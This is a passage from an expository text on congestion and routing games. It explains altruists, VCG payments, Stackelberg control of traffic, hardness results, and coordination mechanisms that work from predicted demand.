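The agents with connections of weight 1 must become altruists, who accept any place in an optimum. On the two roads, connections to A have weight 0 and connections to B have weight 1, so the total weight is 2 and the optimum needs two altruists. If one driver's truck is too wide for A, that driver's connection to B has weight 0 because the driver has no alternative, and one altruist is enough.

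The method also works for loads that aren't optimal, if the planner keeps only the connections that an egoist or an altruist would accept. If no complete assignment remains, no choice of altruists makes those loads stable.

### Paying agents to accept their places

Few people are pure altruists, but many would accept a worse place for enough compensation. Hoefer and Skopalik replace the weights of 0 and 1 with each agent's cost of accepting each place. The same matching algorithm then finds the assignment with the lowest total cost.

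Agents may exaggerate their costs to get more money. To prevent this, the planner can use Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, a standard method from auction theory. Each agent receives an amount that depends only on the other agents' reports, minus the total cost of the others in the chosen assignment. Its net cost is therefore the total cost of the assignment minus an amount it can't influence. The agent does best when the planner minimises the true total, so it has no reason to lie.

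For example, suppose the four drivers don't mind taking A, but would need at least $1, $2, $5 and $6 to accept B. The planner assigns the first two to B and pays each of them $5, the lowest amount the other two asked for. A driver on B who asked for more would either receive the same $5 or lose the place. The payments total $10 and the drivers' costs total $3, so the planner pays an extra $7 to get honest answers.

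Hoefer and Skopalik show that all the necessary matchings take polynomial time to compute in singleton games. Their reduction from Partition shows that in network games it is NP-hard to tell whether the optimum needs no altruist or one, even with three agents and linear delays on a series-parallel network. If the Partition problem has no solution, one of the agents on the chain would stay only as an altruist. Therefore, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the number of altruists within any finite factor.

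### Directing some of the agents

In Stackelberg routing, a planner first chooses strategies for the agents it controls, and the rest then respond selfishly. Controlled agents stay where the planner puts them, while altruists move whenever that would reduce the total delay.

This difference doesn't affect the stability threshold, because altruists have no reason to leave an optimum, but it does matter for ruling out bad equilibria. In the three-agent game, the planner can put two controlled agents on resource 2. The third then chooses resource 1, where its delay is 16 instead of 45, so the optimum is the only outcome. In the game where agent 1 may use resource 1 or 2 and the others may use resource 2 or 3, controlling one agent is enough. If the planner keeps agent 2 on resource 2, agent 1 goes to resource 1 and agent 3 to resource 3. No number of altruists guarantees the optimum in either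 game.

For continuous traffic on parallel machines, *The price of Optimum in Stackelberg games* (Kaporis, Politopoulou and Spirakis, 2005) gives an algorithm that computes the smallest share of the traffic the planner must control to produce the optimum. Hoefer and Skopalik credit later work by Kaporis and Spirakis with extending this result to all networks with a common origin and destination.

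Selfish traffic uses only the quickest routes, so at the optimum the planner must control all the traffic on slower ones. With four units of traffic on the two roads, the optimum has a delay of 2 on A and 4 on B, so the planner must control the two units on B, or half the total. In a network, the planner can find the links on the quickest routes at the optimal delays, then calculate how much of the optimal flow could travel on those links alone, which is an easy maximum-flow problem. The planner must control the rest of the flow.

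The calculation doesn't carry over to whole agents because each agent needs a complete route, and agents on the same links can have different total delays. In the Partition construction, for example, all delays are proportional to the load, so with continuous traffic every marginal cost is twice the delay. The optimum is then already an equilibrium, and the planner needs no control. But with three whole agents, it is NP-hard to tell whether the planner needs to control one of them.

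Controlling too little traffic may achieve nothing. Sharma and Williamson (2009), in *Stackelberg thresholds in network routing games or the value of altruism*, study the smallest amount of traffic a planner must control to reduce the total delay. For example, suppose four units of traffic choose between roads with delays x and x + 2. Selfish traffic puts three units on the first road and one on the second, for a total delay of 12. If the planner sends up to one unit along the second road, selfish drivers adjust and the loads stay the same. The total delay falls only if the planner sends more than one unit that way, and sending 1.5 units produces the optimum of 11.5.

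Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, note that altruists can worsen congestion in some networks with continuous traffic, but identify series-parallel networks as a class where altruists improve it.

If the planner's share of the traffic is fixed and too small to produce the optimum, finding the best way to use it is NP-hard, even for parallel roads with linear delays. On parallel roads, a planner with a share α can still keep the total delay within 1/α times the optimum. *Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks* shows that there is no such guarantee in general by constructing networks with one origin and destination in which the ratio of total delay to the optimum grows with the size of the network, however the planner routes its share.

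### Planning with incomplete information

All of these remedies except local tolls require the planner to know the optimum, and therefore the delay functions and the number of agents. If the delay functions are unknown, the planner can sometimes learn enough by trial and error. *Achieving Target Equilibria in Network Routing Games without Knowing the Latency Functions* (2014) considers a planner who has a target flow and can observe only the equilibrium that follows each intervention. For continuous traffic on a series-parallel network, the planner needs at most one trial per link to find the smallest controlled flow that produces the target.

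The planner has to set the rules before the traffic arrives, so demand may also be uncertain. *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms* studies planners whose prediction of the demand may be wrong. A coordination mechanism increases delays, for example by slowing down a road once its load passes a threshold. The added delay is a real loss because, unlike a toll, it cannot be refunded.

A threshold can stabilise the optimum without adding any delay if the planner predicts the number of drivers correctly. On the two roads, suppose the planner expects four drivers and doubles the delay on A whenever three or more use it. The two drivers on A still need 2 minutes each, but a third would need 6, so the drivers on B prefer to stay there.

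The general mechanism has a parameter β that expresses the planner's confidence in the prediction. For polynomial delays of degree p, β can range from 1 to p + 1. Some equilibrium has a social cost of at most (p + 1)/β times the optimum if the prediction is right, and at most β(p + 1) times the optimum however wrong it is. With affine delays and β = 2, a correct prediction therefore makes an optimum stable, and the best equilibrium under a wrong prediction has at most four times the optimal social cost. At β = 1, both bounds are 2. The bound without any mechanism is about 1.58, so the mechanism is worthwhile only for a planner with a good prediction.

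These guarantees concern the best equilibrium. The paper proves that in general congestion games, a mechanism that makes every equilibrium optimal when the prediction is right cannot have a finite bound that holds for all wrong predictions. For continuous traffic, a mechanism can make the optimum stable for the predicted demand, but in general an arbitrarily small error removes its whole advantage and returns the worst-case ratio to its original value. Networks with a single origin and destination are an exception, and the paper gives a mechanism for them that tolerates small errors.
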